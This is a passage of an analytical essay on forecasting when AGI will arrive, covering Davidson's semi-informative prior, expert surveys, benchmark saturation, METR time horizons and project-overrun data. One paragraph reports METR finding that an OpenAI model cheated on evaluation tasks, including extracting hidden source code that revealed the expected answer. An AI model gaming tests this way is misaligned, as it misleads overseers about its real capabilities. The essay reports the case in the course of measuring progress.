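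The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was asked. They gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty hit, but a median probability of 27.5% when asked how likely it was that AI could do so within ten years. A forecaster could therefore equally well use 50% or 27.5% as the experts' ten-year probability. Levermore scored the answers to only one form of the question, and answers to the other might have scored better or worse.

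Experts' forecasts for general intelligence have moved much earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the year by which they saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Over the same period, the method's median date for AGI, at a first-trial probability of 1/300, moved later, from 2375 at the end of 2016 to 2391 at the end of 2024, because each year of failure also adds a year to the expected wait. It is not yet known which of these changes made the forecast more accurate.

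In the 2024 survey, the median answer to a question about automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two questions differ somewhat, but a gap that large suggests that many researchers had no settled view on the subject. It is also unclear which way the choice of respondents biases the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals where its organisers found names.

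Better tests of the method are coming. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave most milestones better than even odds within ten years, including writing best-selling fiction and beating professionals at every Atari game (TIME, 2024). For a goal that researchers had pursued since 1956, the method at the end of 2023 gives a 2.7% chance over the same ten years with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 5.7% with 1/100. By 2033 either the researchers' forecasts or the method's will look very bad. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a standing panel of AI scientists, other specialists and successful forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. Their answers will make it possible to compare experts with people whose main skill is forecasting, which the 2016 survey does not allow.

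### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Open Philanthropy looked for evidence from other fields on how accurate forecasts over ten years or more tend to be, and found little it could use. Most forecasters had not attached probabilities to their predictions, so one who was right 50% of the time might have been appropriately uncertain or badly overconfident. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

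Open Philanthropy then commissioned the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead on technology, economics, population and other subjects. Open Philanthropy found these results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by asking experts carefully worded political and economic questions and scoring their probabilities. But when he published his main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. His "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead. He found that expert accuracy declined towards chance. Open Philanthropy reads his data as showing a smaller decline than the one people often cite him for, which is a fall to chance after five years.

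Individual forecasters' records are also hard to interpret. Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but Kurzweil's date for the Turing test still looks good. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's forecast, which was based on training compute, and finds its premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, though, so this verdict rests on later expectations rather than an outcome.

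### Why benchmarks fall so quickly

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between, reducing it from 50 problems to 43. Even so, Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in fourteen months.

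At the launch, a forecaster using the method and counting from that month would have given a score of 90% within fourteen months about a 0.4% chance at 1/300 and a 1.2% chance at 1/100. The mistake would have been to put a benchmark in the same class as AGI. Designers want a benchmark to distinguish between current and forthcoming systems, so they discard problems that existing systems already solve, and they gain little from problems on which every system will score zero for decades. They also need answers they can check, which excludes most unsolved research questions. How long a benchmark lasts therefore depends largely on how far beyond current systems its designers aim.

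If the median benchmark lasts one year, the matching first-trial probability is 1/2, which is Laplace's rule. If it lasts two years, the probability is 1/3. A forecaster could make Laplace's rule look well calibrated by testing it only on benchmarks, then use it to predict AGI within a few years. But the benchmark record is no guide to AGI, because the founders of AI did not choose their goal, as benchmark designers do, by measuring what the programs of 1956 could almost do.

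Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI improves on benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experts who saw an even chance that AI would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. A system that solves nearly all of the hardest tier has very probably passed both marks on the easier problems, about four years before 2030. The report also explains why such results may overstate progress at real work. Software benchmarks, for example, don't test how AI handles incomplete information, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others, all of which a household robot would face.

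### How little a dozen related cases can establish

If the eleven milestones were independent, they would be fairly strong evidence about the starting probability. The usual 95% range for a rate based on seven successes in 524 years is about 1/190 to 1/36, which includes 1/100 and excludes 1/300. Under Davidson's formula, the full set of dates and unmet goals is about 40 times as probable with a starting probability of 1/100 as with one of 1/300.

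But the milestones are far from independent. Faster computers and better search methods contributed to both the chess victory and the proof of the Robbins conjecture. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, produced the successes in Go, protein structure, the Turing test and the Olympiad. Driverless taxis also rely on it. The seven successes may therefore reflect two broad advances. The ten tasks from the 2016 survey are not independent either, since language models improved both text generation and coding.

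A standard correction for related cases divides their number by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them. Nobody has measured r for AI milestones. If it were 0.3, eleven cases would carry about as much information as

11/(1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75 independent ones.

As a rough guide, cutting the evidence to a quarter of its strength turns odds of 40 to 1 into about 2.5 to 1. Someone who started with equal weight on 1/100 and 1/300 would then put 71% on 1/100 instead of 98%.

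The unmet goals are related too. AGI by Davidson's definition could presumably hold a two-hour conversation and drive a car wherever a person can, so its arrival alone could raise the count of successes from seven to ten almost at once, and the estimate from about 1/75 to about 1/52.

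## What to do with evidence of progress

By the end of 2026, machines had reached seven of the eleven milestones, but this doesn't change Davidson's forecast for AGI because he designed the method to leave such evidence out. Anyone who thinks the evidence matters has to add it afterwards.

### What the forecast leaves out

Davidson excludes all evidence about the achievements and methods of AI research, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come. He also excludes AI researchers' forecasts, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, physical limits and theorems from computer science. Under this rule, a forecaster in 2021 could not even rule out AGI before 2023 on the grounds that the best systems were still some way off.

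Davidson still uses some of this evidence. He relies on the experts' opinion that AGI is feasible, though not on their predicted dates. He also lists estimates of the computation needed for AGI as excluded, but the lifetime and evolution anchors consist of such estimates. Those two anchors supply about 3.5 of the 7.4 percentage points in his central forecast, so nearly half of it depends on a kind of evidence he says he excludes.

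The method also doesn't account for why a field grows. Davidson points out that fast growth in the number of AI researchers is evidence that earlier research went well, but his researcher-year trials measure only the extra work.

### When Davidson would not use it

A semi-informative prior is of little use when the evidence it excludes is reliable and informative. Davidson gives the example of predicting the next iPhone's release after the date has been announced. More often, the forecaster can measure what fraction of the distance to the goal remains and how fast it is shrinking. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend to estimate when it would pass a given level. The method is also less useful when a goal has clear precursors, because their absence rules out success in the near future, as with the settlement of Mars.

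A known end date causes a different problem because the formula has a long tail. If a forecaster rules out AGI below 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% sure that it needs at most 10⁴⁰, her median is only about 2.2 orders of magnitude above the lower limit. If she becomes 95% sure, her median drops to about 1.1 orders of magnitude above it. The formula makes her expect AGI this close to the lower limit even though she has learned only that it is less likely to need more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

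In 2021, no one knew when AGI would be developed and few people claimed to be able to measure how far away it was, but some forecasters now think they can.

### Six more years without AGI

In the formula m/(N − 1 + n + m), each year that passes without AGI adds one to the past failures, n, and subtracts one from the years left, m, so the denominator stays the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%, at the end of 2020. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the probability falls to 10/379, or 2.6%.

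Almost all of that fall comes from the shorter window. A forecast made in 2020 for the next ten years would have been 10/373, or 2.7%. The chance for the next year drops only from 1/364 to 1/370.

Davidson's central estimate, which mixes several update rules, falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if one rules out AGI until the end of 2025. This implies that he assigned about 3.6 of the original 8 percentage points to the first five years, compared with 2.5 if he had divided them evenly across all sixteen years, probably because he expected the largest training runs to grow fastest early on.

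People disagree about whether 2026 counts as a failure. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day date AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently systems learn new skills, but only 62.7% with the standard software that makes models comparable. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. A benchmark of abstract puzzles also cannot establish that a system meets Davidson's much broader definition of AGI.

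With calendar-year trials, the forecast for 2036 would be the same 2.6% even if AI research had stalled in 2020. One can argue that a starting point should work this way. Excitement about recent results can mislead even well-informed people, as the missed deadlines in Simon and Newell's predictions suggest. A fixed starting point also lets two people find out how much of their disagreement comes from recent events.

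As a final forecast, though, 2.6% is hard to defend. It would be the same whether the systems of 2026 could barely hold a conversation or could do most of a programmer's job. Anyone who gives it as their own probability for AGI has to believe that everything learned about AI since 1956 happens to cancel out. (Compute trials do respond to the growth of training runs since 2020, but not to what the resulting systems can do.)

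### Combining the prior with other evidence

Davidson suggests that a reader who starts from a probability of 5% should ask whether the remaining evidence favours a higher probability, a lower one or neither. He also assesses several kinds of evidence himself. In 2021, AI systems were far from being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research, which made AGI in the next few years less likely. Expert surveys and Cotra's work gave higher probabilities than his, so anyone who trusted them should raise their own. Economic history could support either direction, because American income per person has grown very steadily for 150 years, while many models of the world economy over much longer periods predict faster growth this century.

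He does not say how far each of these should move the forecast. The standard tool for that is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if AGI is coming by 2036 with how probable it is if it isn't:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | AGI by 2036)/P(evidence | no AGI by 2036).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability of AGI by 2036, or odds of 1 to 19. A careful trial then finds that AI agents can complete most research projects that take a person a week. She thinks the chance of seeing such a result by now was 60% if AGI is coming by 2036 and 10% if it isn't. The first chance is six times the second, so she multiplies her odds by 6. They become 6 to 19, which raises her forecast to 24%.

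The table applies several ratios to 5% and to the two ends of Davidson's range.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 | 5.7% | 24% | 57% |
| 19 | 16% | 50% | 81% |
| 171 | 63% | 90% | 97% |

The prior probability still matters when the evidence is fairly strong. A likelihood ratio of 19 raises a prior of 5% to 50%, but it raises a prior of 1% to only 16%.

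The denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI does not arrive by 2036, is harder to estimate. "No AGI by 2036" includes worlds where AGI takes a thousand years and worlds where it arrives in 2040, and in the latter the systems of 2026 would probably look much as they do now. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year rule at 1/300 gives AGI a 2.6% chance by 2036 and a 6.1% chance by 2050. If evidence ruled out every date after 2050 but fitted all the earlier ones equally well, the forecast for 2036 would rise to 2.6/6.1, or 43%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 28. To justify a higher ratio, the forecaster needs evidence that favours, say, 2032 over 2045, and impressive results alone may not do that.

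### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence already used. Suppose the forecaster applies a ratio of 6 for the week-long research projects and then another 6 because experts have shortened their forecasts. Her probability rises from 5% to 65%. But if the experts changed their minds because of those same projects, she learns little from their new dates, and her probability should stay close to the 24% she had after applying the first ratio.

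In November 2026, many people reconsidered their forecast dates after a single report on the AI company Anthropic, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's round-up of revised forecasts. Someone who treats each revision as separate evidence counts that report several times.

The prior can also overlap with the evidence. Davidson's 8% already includes the expected growth in training compute, so a forecaster who starts there cannot raise her estimate again just because training runs are getting larger. She also cannot move all the way towards Cotra's forecast as if it were independent, since both use estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Similarly, a sceptic who rules out AGI until 2029 because current systems are too weak has already counted that weakness, and should not also lower the probability for later years because of it.

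### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated the training compute that AGI would need by averaging several guesses based on biology. To forecast when developers could afford it, she tracked "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median forecast was around 2053.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of Cotra's error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. She therefore expected effective compute to grow only about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, with 3.6 times as much compute and algorithms that used it 3.0 times as efficiently. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also warned that the model was too confident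 because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

In 2023, Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox updated that version with newer data from Epoch AI, and the median moved to 2030. The new date also warrants caution, because updating a few growth rates moved it by thirteen years and nobody knows whether those rates will last.

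Cotra had based her 30% mainly on the same image-recognition study that Davidson used for his exchange rate between research and compute, but the correction brings AGI closer in her model and pushes it further away in part of his. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while total research grows by 11%, one doubling of research is worth about 10.5 doublings of compute, roughly twice Davidson's central value of 5. At an exchange rate of 10, his compute forecast for 2036 on the aggressive spending path falls from 13% to 8.1%. AI research has probably grown faster than 11% a year recently, which would reduce the effect. Davidson's rule uses the discovery only to divide the credit between research and compute, not as evidence that the field is moving faster.

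### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. People first do a large set of tasks, and METR rates each task's difficulty by how long they take (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months.

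Nobody knows what horizon AGI requires. If somebody did, horizons would measure the remaining distance to AGI, and Davidson's prior would be unnecessary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used horizons to predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know which horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend will speed up, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

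Estimates of the required horizon depend partly on impressions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one after seeing how capable a single new model was. If the horizon doubles every four months, this cut brings the date forward by about six months. It was one of several changes that together moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

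Measured horizons are becoming less reliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

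The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for AGI because developers train models mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check, and much intellectual work has no such answers.

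### Evidence from inside the laboratories

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI has released on how its agents perform on its researchers' own tasks. The agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

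Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. There is a real gap, since METR's tests showed the best systems approaching day-long tasks, while OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam also finds that the length of task the agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

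However, the same data contain evidence of rapid progress. The agents now succeed more often at the longer tasks than they did in March at tasks half as long. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so neither the success rate nor its trend is a clean measurement.

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave a central estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed the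 level that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

This is the strongest evidence so far for a short wait, because METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's assessment. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress on those tasks could speed up without much improvement in judgement.

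### Forecasts that still differ by decades

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. thezvi puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

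The dates from the 2024 survey of researchers are much later, at 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. This is partly because the targets differ, since an AI that excels at AI research might still be unable to do many other jobs. It is also partly because the researchers answered before most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 existed. The Metaculus date of 2029 for a long, adversarial Turing test is closer, but passing that test is an easier goal than AGI.

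Davidson's calendar-year rule at 1/300 gives AGI a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in 2027. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI arrives that year as if it doesn't. A superhuman AI researcher is a lesser goal and should start from a higher probability, but the forecast for 2027 still depends almost entirely on recent evidence rather than the history of past projects.

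### Whether funders relied on it too much

In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one critic claimed that Open Philanthropy and other funders expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the typical AI safety researcher did. He blamed this partly on funders giving far too much weight to the semi-informative prior after it had failed to predict the progress that led to the Turing test. He also thought they should have revised Cotra's weights on her biological anchors instead of treating them as settled. He wanted Open Philanthropy to investigate the disagreement and spend some of its budget on the assumption that the safety researchers were right.

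The critic called his own picture of a funder's reasoning very crude and offered no evidence of how funders had used the report. Karnofsky published forecasts for 2060 and 2100 that were far higher than Davidson's, which counts against the charge in his case. Others in the discussion noted that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to become safety researchers, while fear of sounding strange pushes most other people towards later dates, though neither bias shows which group is right.

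The criticism would be fair against anyone who used 8% as a final answer, but Davidson advised against doing that. He wrote that the more confident readers are in detailed arguments about AI, the less they should rely on his prior. He does not seem to have published a new date since his 2023 model. That model's median of 2043 follows from its assumptions and may not be his personal view. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, where he has recently studied what happens once AI speeds up its own development. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists a September 2026 article in which he argues that a shortage of data will slow an "intelligence explosion" but not prevent it.

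## Whether to drop the prior once a problem is judged solved

Davidson advises relying less on the prior as other arguments become more convincing. In the extreme case, when experts declare a problem solved, whether to drop the prior altogether depends on what they mean by "solved". People use the word for several different situations, and most of them leave something to forecast.

### Three meanings of "solved"

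"Solved" can mean that somebody has passed the agreed test, that the main obstacle is gone but nobody has built the thing yet, or only that someone believes they know how to build it.

The atomic bomb went through all three stages. The belief came in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one nucleus set off reactions in others. He did not know which element would sustain it, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which removed the main scientific doubt. On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded a bomb in New Mexico. Someone who called the problem solved in 1933 still had almost twelve years to wait, compared with about two years and seven months for someone who did so after the Chicago experiment.

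A forecast ends only when the test that defines its goal has been passed. For example, machines have passed the five-minute Turing test, but the two-hour version in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet is still open.

Once the main obstacle is overcome, the forecaster still has to estimate how long the building will take. Fallenstein and Mennen compared this point to a plane starting to taxi. A forecaster can use a prior for the time until the obstacle is overcome and the record of past building projects for the time after that. The hardest case is when the judgment that the problem is solved rests on a belief about which route will work, since people who are wrong about the route can be just as confident as people who are right.

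### The case for dropping the prior

The prior represents ignorance of how hard a goal is. Davidson thinks it applies only when that difficulty is deeply uncertain, and not when a project has many close analogues that all took about the same time. Once engineers know what to build, they can usually find such analogues, so they, like the bridge builders, would be wrong to count each year of work as a failure.

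The bomb shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 1942 had applied Davidson's formula and counted failures from 1933. She would have given a bomb within three years a probability of

3/(299 + 9 + 3) = 1.0% at a first-trial probability of 1/300, or 3/(99 + 9 + 3) = 2.7% at 1/100.

People who knew the physics made much better forecasts. In 1942, Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, and his nuclear physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, which they thought too long to affect the war. Their estimate was for Germany, which was short of materials and workers, but the Americans needed about three years from the same date.

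The work that remained after the Chicago experiment was not routine. In July 1944, the scientists at Los Alamos had to abandon their design for a plutonium bomb because reactor-made plutonium would have started reacting too early. They switched to compressing the plutonium with explosives and had a working device a year later. The project was also developing a uranium bomb that did not need this method. The chance of finishing on time was high partly because the project had the resources to pursue two designs.

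Apollo began with less certainty. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing before the end of the decade, only one American had been to space, for fifteen minutes. Engineers understood the physics, but NASA did not decide to send a separate lander down from lunar orbit until July 1962. The first crewed Apollo flight came in October 1968, and the landing on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. The method can count failures from 1926, when Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. At the end of 1960, it would then have put the probability of a landing by the end of 1969 at 2.6% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and at 6.3% with 1/100.

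Both projects are famous because they succeeded, and both had exceptional support, with annual spending that peaked at about 0.4% of the American economy. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) describes Apollo as a near-impossible feat. The two cases show that the prior can be badly wrong once the route is clear, but they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary project takes.

The critic who called the prior useless, in a comment on Epoch AI's guide, made a different argument. He objected to a "first trial", and if he is right, nobody should have used the prior before the breakthrough either.

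### How late projects with a known design finish

Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades comparing the planned and actual schedules of large projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, measured the time from the decision to build a project until it began operating. The last column of the table applies their average overruns to a ten-year plan.

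| Type of project | Average schedule overrun | Share finishing late | Average time for a ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0% | 22% | 10 years |
| Power transmission | 8% | 12% | 10.8 years |
| Roads | 20% | 71% | 12 years |
| Tunnels | 22% | 50% | 12.2 years |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% | 12.2 years |
| Bridges | 23% | 74% | 12.3 years |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 36% | 76% | 13.6 years |
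| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% | 14.2 years |
| Rail | 48% | 80% | 14.8 years |
| Nuclear power | 65% | 93% | 16.5 years |

Even the average nuclear plant takes less than twice as long to build as planned. By contrast, Davidson's prior, set at 1/300, gives a 25% chance of success within a century and a 3% chance that the goal takes more than 10,000 years. If a goal really has become a building project, the uncertainty about its completion date shrinks from centuries to years.

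The median dam was 27% late, but 6% of dams were at least 127% late, and the worst was 402% late. Planners did not predict such delays well. For the Niagara Tunnel in Canada, the owner allowed 36 extra weeks for the tunnelling contract, based on a formal risk analysis meant to provide 90% certainty, but the tunnel opened 42 months late.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier attribute such delays to optimism, which they describe as self-deception, and to deliberate political bias. They reject honest error as an explanation because it would make projects early about as often as late. Planners have also not become more realistic with practice. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found no evidence that schedule estimates for dams had improved over time, and *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that cost overruns stayed high for seventy years.

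Delays vary by country and builder. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) puts the average schedule overrun for road and rail projects at 5.9% in China and 42.7% in rich democracies. In spaceflight, Ansar and Flyvbjerg found that nine in ten NASA missions ran late, by a median of 35%. All fifteen SpaceX missions with schedule data were also late, by a median of 29%, but SpaceX took about four years per mission, compared with about seven for NASA. SpaceX works faster largely because it reuses and improves the same basic designs, whereas NASA built each mission from scratch.

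It is unclear which pattern AGI would follow. Developers train a new model every few months and build on the last one, which resembles SpaceX's approach. But the first AGI would also be the first of its kind, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that slow, custom-built projects perform worst. AGI would also be a software project, and *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* finds that IT has the most extreme cost overruns of the 23 project types it compares, with a distribution so uneven that its mean is infinite. The mean waiting time under Davidson's curve with one virtual success is also infinite. If software schedules behave like software budgets, knowing the design removes less uncertainty than the figures for dams suggest.

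A forecaster can still use the overrun figures to estimate the chance that a developer will meet a deadline. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a company plans to finish in four years and five months. A deadline at the end of 2036 then allows an overrun of 127%, and 94% of dams stayed below that, which suggests a 94% chance of meeting the deadline. If the company instead plans to take seven years and ten months, the deadline allows an overrun of only 27%, and the chance drops to 50%.

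These probabilities are probably too high, because Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied completed dams and their data leave out projects abandoned halfway. Time is also measured from the decision to build, which may come years after experts first say they know how.

Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, gives bleaker figures in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Only 8.5% of projects finish on time and on budget, and only 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. A project can miss its budget or its own target date and still finish well before 2036, so the 8.5% should not be used as the chance of meeting a distant deadline. The drop to 0.5% is more relevant, because a system could pass its test on schedule and still be much less useful than its developers promised.

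### Judgements that came too early

All of this assumes that only engineering work remains. AI researchers, including founders of the field, have believed this before. Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky predicted in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved". A forecaster who trusted them and dropped the prior would have expected AGI by the 1980s or 1990s.

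Later forecasters expected to wait about as long. In the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make current work seem relevant, but far enough off that the forecaster's career will be nearly over before anyone can prove her wrong. If people predict "twenty years" in every decade, another such prediction is weak evidence of how much work remains.

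Autonomous driving is a more recent case. In June 2016, Elon Musk called it "basically a solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American metropolitan areas. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Musk's company, Tesla, started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

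Musk was partly right, since cars now drive themselves in some cities. But even if Tesla's supervised service counts as success, what he expected to take two years took nine, an overrun of 350%. Only the worst dams had overruns that large. No car can yet drive everywhere a person can. Making a car drive itself was less difficult than making it safe in rare situations, and the early demonstrations included few of those.

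Forecasters who hear that fusion is "solved" may confuse a successful experiment with a working power station. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers that delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a fuel capsule, and the capsule released 3.15 megajoules. This achieved ignition, a goal researchers had pursued for decades. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the fusion released, and a power station would have to repeat the shot several times a second. The laboratory's director, Kimberly Budil, said at the announcement that a power plant would probably need a few decades of further research. A forecaster who dropped the prior for fusion electricity because of this result would have been more confident than she was.

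### Protein structure, a judgement that largely held

In November 2020, the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate as laboratory experiments for most of the proteins in the contest. John Moult, one of the contest's founders, said that "in some sense the problem is solved". By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists around the world were using them. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

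Moult's qualification was justified. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of a single protein chain, but biologists also wanted to know how several proteins fit together, how a protein changes shape as it works, what a mutation does to it and how it binds to a drug. Later systems made progress on some of these questions. Knowing a chain's final shape also does not explain how the chain folds into it.

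The judgement held because the goal was narrow and the evidence was strong. The organisers gave every team proteins whose structures were not yet public, then scored the predictions against the experimental results. They had run the contest since 1994, so they knew what ordinary progress looked like. Moult was also judging an existing result from somebody else's system, whereas Musk was predicting his own company's success.

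### A weighted forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether to believe such a judgement can weight the two forecasts:

P = q·B + (1 − q)·S.

Here q is the probability that the judgement is right, B is the chance of finishing by the deadline if it is right, and S, which comes from the prior, is the chance if it is wrong. The formula follows from the rules of probability. For AGI by 2036, S = 5% is close to Davidson's 4.6%, his central estimate assuming no AGI by the end of 2025. Suppose B is 80%, which would suit a company planning to finish in about six years.

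| Chance that the judgement is right (q) | Calculation | Chance of success in time (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% | 42.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% | 12.5% |

Even a judgement that is probably wrong can raise the forecast a lot, to two and a half times the prior at q = 0.1. The exact value of S matters much less once q is substantial, and setting it to zero lowers the middle forecast only from 42.5% to 40%. Most disputes about whether to keep the prior are therefore about the value of q.

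Using the full prior for S counts part of the chance of success twice, because the prior already allowed for the possibility that researchers had found the route. If the forecaster's original 5% assumed a 3% chance that they had, those cases contributed 3% × 80%, or 2.4 percentage points. The correct value for S is the chance of success in all the other cases, which is (5% − 2.4%)/97%, or about 2.7%. This correction lowers the forecast from 12.5% to 10.4% at q = 0.1 and hardly changes it at q = 0.9.

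The formula also shows why dropping the prior completely is risky. If the deadline passes without success, the forecaster should lower her confidence in the judgement to

q(1 − B)/[q(1 − B) + (1 − q)(1 − S)].

With the same B and S, a starting q of 0.5 falls to 0.17, and a starting q of 0.9 falls to 0.65. Dropping the prior amounts to setting q to 1, and the formula then always gives 1, so the forecaster would never doubt the route, however many deadlines she missed. Keeping even a little weight on the prior lets her forecast move back toward it if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

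### Estimating the chance that the judgement is right

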